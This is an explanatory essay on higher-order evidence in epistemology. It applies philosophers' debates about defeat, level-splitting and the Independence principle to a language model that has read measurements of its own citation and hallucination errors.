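# Evidence of a language model's own unreliability as a reason to defer

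## What is higher-order evidence, and what counts as such evidence for a language model?

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliably a reasoner handled a question or the evidence on it. First-order evidence bears on the question directly. If someone wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes, the results of stroke trials are first-order evidence, and the news that the person who summarised the trials was drunk at the time is higher-order evidence. Both terms come from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, where philosophers developed them with human reasoners in mind.

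Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also gather studies on a disputed question and draw a conclusion from them. Researchers have measured how often these models invent citations, miss relevant studies or overstate findings. A model with a search tool can find those measurements as easily as it finds the studies. It then has both kinds of evidence: trial results that point to an answer, and measurements suggesting that models like it often get such answers wrong.

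### The pilot and the doctor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* opens with a version of the best-known case. Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time.

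The altitude is not evidence about how much fuel Aisha has. Still, it would seem reckless to head out over the Pacific relying on that calculation. Philosophers disagree about whether she should become less confident that she has enough fuel, but they agree that the case is odd because her new evidence is about herself rather than the plane.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives a more everyday case. A medical resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and a nurse then points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. Knowing how lack of sleep affects people's thinking, the resident becomes less sure of the diagnosis until there is time to recheck it. Christensen adds that the resident might also know that they have diagnosed poorly when short of sleep in the past, which would be a more specific warning than a fact about people in general.

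In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting traces the term "higher-order evidence" to Thomas Kelly's work on disagreement between equally able thinkers. Whiting also distinguishes mistakes caused by too little information from mistakes in using the information people have. Aisha and the resident worry about the second kind. Nothing is missing from Aisha's instruments, and nobody suggests that the resident overlooked a test.

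### How such a warning differs from a red light on a wall

Plenty of ordinary evidence also weakens a conclusion without suggesting that it is false. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall's appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour, but the lamp doesn't show that the wall is some other colour. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, call such evidence an undercutting defeater. Evidence of hypoxia seems to undercut a calculation in much the same way, so it isn't obvious why it should be treated separately.

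Richard Feldman's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to Aisha, starts from what a person can still think after getting the new evidence. Someone who learns about the lamp can still think that looking red is generally a sign of being red, and that she responded properly to what she saw. Aisha can't think either of the corresponding things about her fuel, because if she takes the altitude seriously, she has to doubt whether the gauges ever supported her answer and whether she read them competently.

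Christensen agrees that there is a difference but doubts that Feldman has fully captured it, because some ordinary undercutting evidence also removes the general link. Suppose a witness saw a yellow Hummer on a murder victim's street, and Jocko drives a yellow Hummer. We then learn that a lender repossessed Jocko's car a month before the murder. The sighting no longer connects Jocko with the crime at all, even though nobody reasoned badly.

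Christensen's own account uses a logic puzzle: all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. A subject works this out, feels sure of it, and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that severely impairs this sort of reasoning in 80% of people, who still feel normal and defend absurd answers with complete confidence. Christensen holds that she should become much less confident, even if she happens to be immune and reasoned flawlessly. The drug doesn't change the fact that the premises entail her answer, so she has to set aside, at least in part, reasons that are as good as before. By contrast, the person looking at the wall can give all her evidence its full weight, because once the lamp is included, that evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the wall is red.

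The drug warning also gives only the person it is about a reason to doubt the answer. A clear-headed friend who knows the same puzzle and knows about the coffee has no such reason.

Christensen illustrates the same difference by asking how a scientist would judge the evidence in advance. On Sunday she thinks that a certain instrument reading on Monday would make her hypothesis very likely. If she supposes that a power surge will throw the instrument off, she can already see on Sunday that the reading would no longer mean much. If she supposes instead that someone will slip her a drug that distorts her judgment of explanations, then from her point of view on Sunday the reading would still make the hypothesis likely, because the drug doesn't affect the instrument. Yet once she has the reading on Monday and learns about the drug, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. The surge creates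 no such mismatch between what she thinks on Sunday and what she should think on Monday.

### How a model and a panel of reviewers reach an answer

A language model produces text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it and on patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When someone asks whether a supplement prevents an illness, the model may recall studies, which means generating titles and findings that resemble its training data, with no stored library to check them against. Or it may query a search engine and open some of the results. Any abstracts or full papers it reads become part of the text it continues from. It then weighs what it has read. A large trial should count for more than a small one, but nothing guarantees that the model applies this rule, or applies it consistently. Finally, it writes an answer with citations. The result is a model synthesis, and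 an error at any step can carry into later steps.

Saying that a model "believes" its conclusion, or holds it with 80% confidence, here describes the roles that one of its states plays. Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) requires a belief to serve as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and to guide what the system does. A judgment against that belief should affect how the system qualifies its report and whether it asks for a check. Some evidence suggests that capable models have states like this. For *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 judgments and decisions on each of 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they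 had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked those answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models it did much worse. The probabilities that the capable models stated were also fairly good measurements of the hidden number. None of this settles whether models really believe things. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as tests for an internal representation of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs according to many theories, but allows that they might not according to a theory tied closely to human psychology. Anyone who denies that models have beliefs can read a claim about what a model should believe as a claim about which answer it should output, with what stated probability and what caveats.

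A graded review answers the question about the supplement by a set procedure. Named experts decide in advance which outcomes matter, search systematically for studies, combine the results where they can, and rate how certain the combined finding is. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes many such reviews, uses a scale called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). In a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five things that reviewers consider: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies looked at somewhat different people or outcomes), imprecision, and publication bias. Under NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research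 Council, trials of a treatment start at "high" and observational studies at "low". Reviewers then move the rating by one or two levels for each factor, and it can't fall below "very low". The review protocol *Screening for periodontal diseases by non-dental health professionals* reprints the standard definitions, which come to this:

| GRADE level | What the reviewers are claiming |
|---|---|
| High | They are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate |
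| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate |

The rating describes certainty, while the estimate gives the size of the effect. One of the handbook's sample tables covers probiotics for children on antibiotics. Among children under five, seven studies put the rate of diarrhoea at 8.9% with probiotics and 22.3% without. Because the certainty is moderate, the table states that probiotics "probably" decrease it. For older children the certainty is low, so the table uses "may" instead. A finding of "little or no effect" with moderate certainty therefore means that the supplement probably does almost nothing, which is a much stronger claim than that its effect is unknown.

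Suppose a model finds six studies on whether a supplement prevents an illness, reports all six as positive, and concludes that it does. A panel of reviewers has concluded, with moderate certainty, that the supplement has little or no effect. The model can also read how often models get this kind of work wrong. The supplement is imaginary, but this situation is ordinary for a model with a search tool.

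### Sources, selection and weighing

In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye uses "higher-order evidence" broadly, for evidence about whether a belief is rational, how reliable the believer is, what evidence she has, and what that evidence supports. In this sense, a record of any sort of error in model syntheses counts. But errors at quite different points can lead to a wrong "yes" about the supplement, and the record's significance depends on where the error occurs.

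The error may be in the sources, if one of the six studies doesn't exist or found no benefit. Ye compares a detective who learns that she has been reasoning under the influence of a drug with one who learns that somebody planted the fingerprints. A fabricated citation is much like the planted fingerprints, so a model that discovers one should discard that study and reason from the other five. A general rate of fabrication doesn't single out a study, but it still affects how reliably a reference in the model's list indicates a real trial. Misreporting a paper that the model has open is harder to classify, because the model makes the error while handling the evidence. Even so, its later weighing of the evidence could be faultless and still lead to a false answer, because it starts from a false report.

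All six studies could instead be real and correctly reported, while the search missed the large trials that found no effect. This is a failure of selection. Ye also gives an example of this kind, in which someone drugs a doctor so that she fails to notice crucial symptoms. Even if she analyses everything she does notice impeccably, her diagnosis is unlikely to be right. Learning about the drug therefore gives her evidence that she is unreliable, but not that she is irrational, on the view that being rational means believing what one's evidence supports.

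The remaining possibility is that the model weighs the evidence badly. It might have every relevant trial, correctly reported, and still misjudge what they show together, for instance by treating six small, poorly controlled trials as proof. It is then in the same position as Aisha and the sleepless resident.

Christensen's comparisons show why only this last failure, bad weighing, matches the philosophers' usual case. Suppose an outside expert sees the model's list of six positive studies. If the list came from a process that invents references, or from a search that favours positive results, she can work out beforehand that it would support "yes" less well, and she would have to discount it just as the model should. This is like the power surge case. But if the six trials are real, complete and correctly reported, and the only worry is that the model weighs them badly, they bear on the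 supplement exactly as they would if nobody had measured a model's errors. The expert can weigh them herself without considering the model's record, so only the model has a reason to hold back.

A philosopher who denies that higher-order evidence should lower anyone's confidence in a well-supported conclusion can therefore still want the model to be less confident in its "yes" because of invented references and missed trials. The remedies also differ. The resident can recheck the same chart after a night's sleep, but a model that rereads the same six skewed studies may well reach the same answer, however carefully it reasons.

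Warnings also vary in how specific they are. The nearest human parallel to a published error rate is a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*. A witness who saw a murder at close range picks a man out of a line-up, then learns of research showing that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially when they were under stress. The research describes witnesses in general, so it isn't obvious how much it should count against this witness's identification. A model has the same difficulty when it reads error rates measured on other models, perhaps older ones. Agolli describes a more specific warning. An AI agent examines a software library's code and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations that share this one's features usually turn out to be defective,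 but doesn't identify any particular error.

The reviewers' verdict of "little or no effect" is evidence about the supplement, because they drew it from trials, and it also suggests that the model went wrong somewhere. Christensen describes a similar case, in which two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other gets $45. For the first friend, the answer of $45 is partly evidence about the bill and partly evidence that one of them has made a mistake. A published error rate, by contrast, can cast doubt on the model's "yes" but contains no results about the supplement.

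## Should evidence of unreliability lower confidence in a conclusion?

Most philosophers who write about cases like Aisha's think evidence of unreliability should lower confidence in a conclusion. *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2013) describes this as the majority view before arguing against it. The debate is mostly about misleading warnings, where the reasoner was thinking clearly all along. Nobody would defend Aisha's answer if lack of oxygen had spoiled her calculation. The disagreement is over whether she should lose confidence when the calculation was right and she has only learned that it might be wrong. Those who say yes think her answer loses its justification, and they call this loss higher-order defeat.

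### Why ignoring the warning looks dogmatic

In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen describes a case in which a reliable source tells Alicia that Karla's birthday is in May if and only if Kayla's isn't, and that either Kayla or both of the twins Layla and Lola have May birthdays. Alicia works out that Karla's birthday isn't in May unless Layla's is, and becomes 99% confident of it. Then she learns that someone slipped her a drug before she started. People who feel sure of their answers to such puzzles while on this drug are wrong 30% of the time, and Alicia had the same record when she took it at parties. She lowers her confidence to about 70%.

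Christensen thinks that is the rational response. To stay 99% confident, Alicia would need a reason to think the drug hadn't affected her. Her only available reason is that the two facts are true, they entail her answer, and she reached that answer, so the drug can't have interfered. If she did reason well, every step of this argument is correct. But it relies on the same reasoning that the drug gives her cause to doubt, and someone whose reasoning the drug had impaired could make the same argument and feel just as certain.

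Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, gives an everyday version. John rightly believes that he drives better than most people. He then reads in the newspaper that people tend to overrate their abilities, including their driving. John is in fact one of the few who don't, but if he keeps his opinion unchanged, he is treating himself as an exception, and his only reason for doing so is the opinion in question. A language model that reads how often models misjudge trials is in the same position. It can't show that it is an exception by arguing that its six trials really do prove the supplement works.

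Setting off for Hawaii would also be reckless, which suggests that Aisha isn't entitled to be 99% sure she has enough fuel. If she were, it would be hard to see why she shouldn't go.

### What the warning asks of a good reasoner

A warning about someone's thinking, like the one about the drugged coffee, may give a bystander no reason for doubt. Christensen finds the same oddity in a case of Thomas Kelly's. Alice and Ben share some evidence, and Alice concludes from it that a claim is true and tells Ben. Ben might reasonably become a little more confident because Alice believes the claim, but Alice can't count her own opinion as a further reason to believe it. This seems to conflict with the idea that people with the same evidence and background beliefs should draw the same conclusions. Christensen's explanation is that Alice's opinion serves as a check on Ben's thinking, in case he was inclined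 the other way, but can't serve as a check on her own.

A reasoner who heeds the warning must also set aside evidence that she still has. In Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), a pilot called Amelia can see her instruments clearly and may even have the fuel formula written down in front of her. Given the formula, it is a mathematical fact that the readings indicate enough fuel. If she weighed that calculation against her risk of hypoxia, the calculation would outweigh the risk, because correct mathematics leaves no room for doubt. No warning could then count against any sound calculation, however impaired the person doing it was likely to be. Christensen concludes that she has to judge her reliability without using the calculation at all.

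He admits that this can break a law of probability. In a second version, Amelia spends the flight on Alicia's birthday puzzle, using a note from a reliable friend, and then notices her altitude. The altitude gives her no reason to distrust the note, so she stays confident in the two facts on it but becomes less confident in what they entail. Under that law, she should be at least 95% confident in anything that follows from the two facts if she is 95% confident that both are true. Christensen thinks she should lower her confidence anyway, and that even this best response is rationally imperfect. He borrows an idea from the ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, who holds that the best choice in a moral dilemma can still leave something to regret. He doesn't think Amelia is to blame for the imperfection.

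Christensen holds that even a perfect reasoner would have to lower her confidence in a conclusion, because she too could get strong but misleading evidence that someone had drugged her. Schwarz disagrees in *Christensen on ideal rationality*. He argues that an ideally rational agent is certain of every logical truth simply because her degrees of confidence fit together. She didn't reach that certainty by reasoning, so evidence that her reasoning is faulty has no bearing on it. That seems a fair objection to Christensen's claim about ideal agents. But Schwarz is inclined to agree that ordinary thinkers, who can't see everything their evidence entails, should lose confidence. A model that reaches its conclusion by producing text piece by piece is much closer to an ordinary thinker than to an ideal agent.

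### Stating Independence

Christensen's Independence principle requires a reasoner to judge her reliability on a question without relying on the reasoning under challenge. The idea is easy to grasp, but it is hard to state a version that gives the right result in every case.

Christensen asks the reasoner to set aside only the direct bearing of her first-order evidence on the answer, so she can still use that evidence for other purposes. Suppose that one of the friends splitting a restaurant bill knows the other is bad at sums containing sevens, and tonight's total has three sevens in it. The total is first-order evidence about what each of them owes, but it is also a good reason to trust the other friend less than usual. A rule that told people to ignore all their first-order evidence would stop them from using the total for this second purpose.

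A person also has to set aside the fact that the evidence supports their answer, not only the particular reasoning they used to reach it. Alicia could forget how she reached her answer and still take the two birthday facts as given. Since those facts entail the answer, any assessment that takes the entailment into account will come out in her favour.

In Christensen's working version, a person's confidence in an answer should match how likely the answer is, given that she reached her initial confidence on the basis of her evidence, and given what she knows about her own reliability. She may not use what the evidence directly supports. In effect, she treats herself as a measuring device whose reading is her initial confidence. The result can also be higher confidence. If she puts the chance of rain at 50% and then learns that she is usually too optimistic about the weather, she should raise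 her estimate.

Facts about the reasoning can still affect how much to trust it. If the drug didn't affect thinking about people whose names begin with K or L, Alicia could trust herself more for that reason. Similarly, a model can consider that its six trials are all small, or that models do better on certain kinds of questions. But it cannot argue that because the trials prove the supplement works, its "yes" must be one of the correct answers.

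Andrew Moon proposed a counterexample in which someone seems right to rely on a disputed belief. Boris knows that Cho is reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, then Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Quinn, about whom Boris knows nothing else, says that Peggy isn't there. Boris dismisses this, apparently by relying on the belief that Quinn disputes. Christensen replies that Boris can dismiss Quinn's claim without relying on that belief. Boris knows that a reliable source made a claim, that a stranger denied it, and that the source had warned that the stranger would be unreliable if the claim were true. Beliefs formed in such circumstances are usually right, he argues, and Boris can see this without assuming anything about Peggy.

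Kelly raises a different worry, that Independence makes it too easy to be rational. Someone could misjudge the evidence completely, then receive a warning, set the evidence aside and count as rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen answers that this person has responded well to the warning but is still less rational than someone who also judged the evidence correctly.

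It also matters what a reasoner should do when she has no independent information about her reliability. Katia Vavova and Christensen distinguish two versions of the principle:

- Revise the belief unless there is good independent reason to trust it.
- Revise the belief if there is good independent reason to think it mistaken.

The two versions give different results for moral beliefs. Adam Elga points out that someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs has nothing left with which to check whether she is a good judge of morality. She would have to give them all up under the first version but can keep them under the second, since she has no independent reason for distrust either. Vavova and Christensen argue that only the first version leads to scepticism.

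The two versions require different evidence before a model should lose confidence. Suppose nobody has tested how well models weigh supplement trials. Under the first version, a model should lose confidence in its reading of those trials because there is no independent evidence that the reading is reliable. Under the second, it should lose confidence only if tests show that sufficiently similar models do badly on sufficiently similar tasks. The second version is more plausible, but under it, knowing that language models make mistakes isn't enough reason for a model to doubt a particular answer.

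A warning about unreliability can also be too broad to use. If it covered everything a model reads, it would cover the model's reading of the paper that reported the error rate. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can have reason to doubt all of their reasoning at once, although it is hard to say where the limit falls, because doubts come in degrees. Error rates for weighing trials raise this problem less, because a model could be poor at judging what six trials jointly show and still read a percentage correctly.

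### Lasonen-Aarnio's argument against defeat

Christensen accepts that requirements of rationality can conflict. Suppose that Aisha's gauges and maps entail that she has enough fuel. Learning her altitude only adds to her evidence, so her total evidence still entails it. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, it requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel. But according to defenders of defeat, it also requires her to suspend judgment, and she can't do both.

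Lasonen-Aarnio asks what system of rules could allow for this. She starts from a common picture on which a belief is rational when it comes from following correct rules, each of which specifies what to believe in given circumstances. One such rule might be to believe that things are as they look, unless there is reason to think that looks are misleading. Imagine a woman who sees snow falling outside and then gets strong but false evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people misjudge how things look to them. The rule still applies, because she hasn't taken the drug, so it does look to her as though it is snowing, and she has no evidence that looks are misleading.

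Anyone who thinks that she should now doubt the snow must therefore say that following a correct rule isn't enough to make a belief rational. The person must also lack strong evidence that the belief is flawed. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this a two-tiered theory. But if it is now rational to suspend judgment, some correct rule must require that too, and it conflicts with the rule that still requires belief. Lasonen-Aarnio considers several responses to this conflict.

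The defender might write exceptions into the rules, so that people should trust how things look unless they have evidence that they are misapplying this rule. But someone could then get evidence that she had misapplied the amended rule, or that the amended rule was wrong. That would call for another exception, and so on without end.

A single rule might instead list the rational response to every possible situation, leaving no other rule for it to conflict with. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this an Über-rule. She imagines someone reading its recommendation off a chart while a trustworthy oracle says that the recommendation for this very situation is incorrect. The oracle's testimony seems to defeat whatever the chart recommends. Lasonen-Aarnio grants that leaving the rule undefined in such situations might work. She mainly objects that nobody could state an Über-rule in any finite, informative way,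 so it couldn't guide anyone. Accepting one would also mean that the ordinary rules people take themselves to follow, including rules of valid inference, were never correct.

The defender could also admit that the rules conflict and that Aisha will break one whatever she does. That is close to Christensen's position. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that this view doesn't explain why suspending judgment is the better of the two failures. To explain that, the defender would have to say that some rules outweigh others.

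The result is a hierarchy in which the rule about heeding warnings overrides the rule about following the evidence. But a person could get evidence that this ranking is wrong or that she is applying it badly. If such evidence can never defeat the ranking, the hierarchy has an Über-rule at the top, with the problems already described. If it can, the defender needs a ranking of rankings, then a ranking of those, and so on forever.

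Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it better to give up the assumption that made these options necessary, though she doesn't claim to have refuted any of them. On her view, a belief can be rational even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. A correct way of reasoning may lead someone to a conclusion and also to the belief that this way of reasoning is flawed. She denies that this belief obliges the person to stop reasoning that way.

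She says people who ignore such warnings are unreasonable because they show dispositions that are bad for getting at the truth. So she and Christensen would both criticise a pilot who flies on regardless, but they disagree about whether the pilot's belief is irrational and about which failing a theory of rationality should describe.

### How well the replies work

Skipper defends the built-in exceptions. He points out that a "correct" rule could mean one that never leads from truths to a falsehood, or one that it is always rational to use. *Modus ponens*, the rule that takes people from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", is correct in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that it is correct in the second. Skipper proposes that people should follow *modus ponens* unless some correct rule requires them to believe that *modus ponens* is wrong, or that they are likely to misapply it. He accepts that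 warnings about the amended rule call for a second layer of exceptions, and that the layers never end. But someone who has just learned that she may have taken a drug that impairs reasoning only needs the first layer, which requires her to give up her conclusion.

This is a good answer to the complaint about guidance, since rules that give no guidance in strange cases are still very useful to people. It works less well in those cases. If someone learns that the amended rule is wrong but not why, she can't tell whether to go back to plain *modus ponens* or to keep suspending judgment. Skipper suggests that there may be no definite answer. A model that reads about other models' errors in weighing trials is in an ordinary case, so the first exception covers it.

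Skipper also has a reply for those who prefer two-tiered theories. These theories have a second tier because a belief can follow a correct rule and still be irrational. So a correct rule can recommend a belief that rationality doesn't require, and conflicting recommendations needn't produce conflicting requirements. This removes the contradiction but doesn't settle which recommendation to follow. Skipper thinks a hierarchy could settle that in ordinary cases. Beyond that, he claims only that there is no general reason to expect every two-tiered theory to fail.

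Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, rejects the demand for guidance. A theory of what makes beliefs justified can be true even if nobody could follow it, just as a theory of what knowledge is needn't help anyone acquire it. He also argues that the oracle argument wrongly assumes that a belief could be justified under the Über-rule in the same situation in which a trustworthy oracle tells the person that it isn't. The oracle's testimony is part of that situation, so once she has given it, the rule no longer supports the belief.

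Conee draws a comparison with a theory that correctly identifies some simple claim that a person isn't thinking about. Showing her the claim wouldn't refute the theory, because she would then be thinking about it and the theory would no longer imply that she wasn't.

The oracle might also deny that suspending judgment is justified. Conee replies that it still is, because suspending judgment doesn't need any support. It is justified whenever someone lacks good enough reason to believe or disbelieve, and the oracle has given no such reason. Conee acknowledges that this limits defeat, which is partly what Lasonen-Aarnio wanted.

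Conee's reply addresses the oracle and the charge of endless complexity, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a warning. Skipper's first layer of exceptions is more useful for that. The point about suspending judgment is also hard to extend to degrees of confidence, because a model that states a probability of 60% has taken a position, and someone can reasonably ask what supports it.

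Darren Bradley defends the Über-rule in a 2019 paper. According to Conee, one of Bradley's points is that the rule could have been right about what to believe both before and after the oracle spoke, because her testimony is new evidence. Conee agrees, but notes that Lasonen-Aarnio's oracle is talking about the situation that already includes her testimony. Answering Lasonen-Aarnio's argument therefore requires Conee's reply, since Bradley's point only answers an easier version of it.

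A separate objection comes from probability theory. A pilot who hasn't boarded yet is in the position of Christensen's scientist on Sunday, who could see that a drug wouldn't change what her instrument's reading meant. Before the flight, the pilot's most accurate plan is to believe whatever the dials support and ignore any news about hypoxia. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* takes this as a serious difficulty for standard accounts of defeat. But the plan's expected accuracy depends on the pilot carrying it out correctly, and hypoxia would make that doubtful.

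The paper explores treating a person's judgments as readings from an instrument. If someone's colour vision turns out to be no better than chance, seeing a wall as red should leave her as unsure of its colour as she was before she looked. The paper argues that this approach doesn't fit the usual account of defeat, on which people become unsure what rationality requires of them. But it suits a model's position quite well. "A model like this one, with this search tool, answered yes" is an ordinary fact, and anyone, including the model, can reason from it if they know how often such answers are right.

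### Keeping the conclusion and doubting the evidence

If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, it can be rational to hold a conclusion while believing that one's evidence probably doesn't support it. This view is called level-splitting, and its other defenders include Weatherson and Williamson. It is attractive because it applies each piece of evidence only to its own subject. Aisha would base her belief about the fuel on her gauges and her belief about her reasoning on her altitude.

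Sophie Horowitz's example of a detective, which Christensen retells, makes this look much less attractive. Sam works late into the night on a jewel theft and becomes highly confident that Lucy did it. His partner, whom he has every reason to trust, tells him that he almost always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. Sam decides that the evidence probably doesn't point to Lucy after all, but he remains just as confident that she is the thief. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment.

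Horowitz argues that if it were rational to level-split, or stay confident in an answer despite evidence that one's reasoning is unreliable, it would be rational to do so repeatedly, with absurd results. Suppose a model reads that models like it get half of a certain type of question wrong. It answers 20 such questions and stays 90% confident in every answer. It should then expect about 18 of them to be right, which would give it a reason to conclude that the warning doesn't apply to it, even though it hasn't checked any of its answers. This is called bootstrapping, and it is a serious problem for level-splitting.

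It doesn't show that akrasia is always irrational. Imagine that Chloe is looking at a clock with no numerals, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but she can't see this precisely, so she should be most confident in 20 and somewhat less confident in 19 and 21. But she knows that if the hand is at 19 or 21, she ought to be less confident in 20 than she is. She can work out that her confidence in 20 might be too high and can't be too low.

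Several philosophers who take warnings seriously accept that Chloe is rational. They say her case differs from Sam's because, unusually, one can predict that the most rational belief will differ from the truth. Sam has no reason to expect that. If he read the forensic evidence properly, it would probably lead him to the thief, and a proper reading of trials is a good guide to whether a supplement works.

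Michael Titelbaum rejects both defeat and level-splitting, arguing that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He assumes that akrasia, holding a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it, is irrational. So if Aisha's evidence requires her to believe that she has enough fuel, she can't rationally think that rationality forbids that belief. She may be unsure what situation she is in, but she can't rationally be mistaken about what that situation requires. On this view, often called the right-reasons view, she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Chloe's clock case is a problem for anyone who assumes that akrasia is always irrational, although some philosophers deny that the case is possible.

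The right-reasons view avoids Sam's odd combination of beliefs, but only by making the warning irrelevant, which is the dogmatism that made defeat attractive. Declan Smithies defends a similar view as an account of ideal rationality, on which a perfect thinker always knows what rationality requires of her. That may be right about a perfect thinker, but it is harder to accept as advice for a pilot at high altitude, or for a model with evidence of how often other models have failed.

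### Whether the principle undermines itself

Higher-order evidence can also cast doubt on the principle of defeat. Some able philosophers reject the principle, and disagreement among capable people is a standard reason to doubt one's own reasoning. Suppose someone believes the principle, and this disagreement makes him doubt both the principle and another of his beliefs. The principle then requires him to lose confidence in both. But losing confidence in the principle seems to take away his reason for changing the other belief. If he then undoes every change he made because of the principle, he regains his belief in it, and the process starts again.

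Elga answers that the principle does not apply to itself. He draws on an argument from David Lewis and Hartry Field that a person's most basic ways of forming beliefs have to recommend themselves. This exemption stops the loop, but it is awkward for a defender of defeat, since the principle was supposed to stop people from making exceptions of themselves.

Christensen denies that the loop starts. The principle requires people to respond to warnings, and it makes no exception for those who come to doubt the principle itself. So a person can have good reason to doubt it and still be irrational if he breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this means accepting some rational akrasia, because he would be following a principle that he suspects is wrong. Many defenders already accept akrasia in the case of the clock, so this is a smaller concession than it may seem. But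 then they can't dismiss level-splitting just because it is akratic. They need an objection such as bootstrapping, which shows what goes wrong in a case like Sam's.

### What the model should do about the supplement

To compare the positions, suppose that the model's six trials are real, correctly reported and the only ones that exist, so the only doubt is whether the model weighed them correctly. The reviewers' verdict raises the separate question of deference, so it is set aside for now. In one version, the trials are good enough to support "yes". In the other, they are too small and poorly controlled to support it, and the model has overrated them. In both versions, the model answers "yes" and then reads the same measurements of how often models weigh trials badly.

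| Position | If the trials support "yes" | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order defeat | Become less confident in "yes" | Become less confident in "yes" |
| Level-splitting | Keep "yes", but think that the trials probably don't support it | Give up "yes", because the trials never supported it |
| Right reasons | Keep "yes", and believe that the trials support it | Give up "yes", and recognise that the trials don't support it |

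Conee would have the model suspend judgment if the warning is strong enough, while Christensen would have it adjust its confidence to match its expected reliability. In the second version, the model would still have made a mistake at the start. Lowering its confidence reduces the effect of that mistake but doesn't make the model as rational as one that weighed the trials properly.

The other two positions give different advice in the two versions, and the model cannot tell which version it is in. Suppose 100 models are in this situation, and 70 of them have weighed the trials well. If someone tells them all to keep "yes" only if the trials support it, all 100 will keep it, because the 30 that weighed them badly also think the trials support it. If someone tells them to become less confident, all 100 can follow the instruction, but the 70 will be less confident than the trials warrant, an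 imperfection that Christensen accepts.

Lasonen-Aarnio could say that the 70 would have been justified in staying confident, although she would criticise them for ignoring the warning. An evaluator who knows what the trials support could use that distinction to grade the answers afterwards, but a model can't use it while deciding how confident to be, so defeat is the better principle for that decision.

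## How often do language models invent or misreport sources?

To decide how far to doubt its answer, a model needs test results from similar models on similar tasks. Published "hallucination" rates look like such results, but researchers and journalists use that word for at least four different errors. When it answers the question about the supplement, a model could:

- give a false answer to a factual question, such as how much of the supplement people usually take
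- cite a trial that doesn't exist
- cite a real trial but get its authors, year or identifier wrong
- cite a real trial for a claim that the trial doesn't support

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen to 4.2%, from 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures match an "internal hallucination benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement also describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, and 12.2 is about three times 4.2. The benchmark therefore probably measures how often a model claims abilities it doesn't have, and 4.2% is not the chance that a cited trial is invented.

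### False answers to factual questions

AA-Omniscience is a test of 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law and health. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, calculates a hallucination rate by taking the questions a model didn't get right and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. According to the news summary *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a rate of 50%, which means it gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it didn't get right and declined to answer the other half.

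Opus 5's hallucination rate was 14 points higher than the previous version's. Yet The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved by 7 points on AA-Omniscience, while also answering more often when it was uncertain. To see how both can happen, suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 32. Its hallucination rate is 18 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 36%. A newer model gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, so its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. But 25% of the newer model's answers are wrong, compared with 26% of the older one's, so a reader has slightly less reason to doubt a single answer from the newer model, despite its higher hallucination rate.

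OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of newer models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The test is good evidence that Astra improved on Sol, but Astra can't use the results to estimate how often its own answers are wrong in ordinary use.

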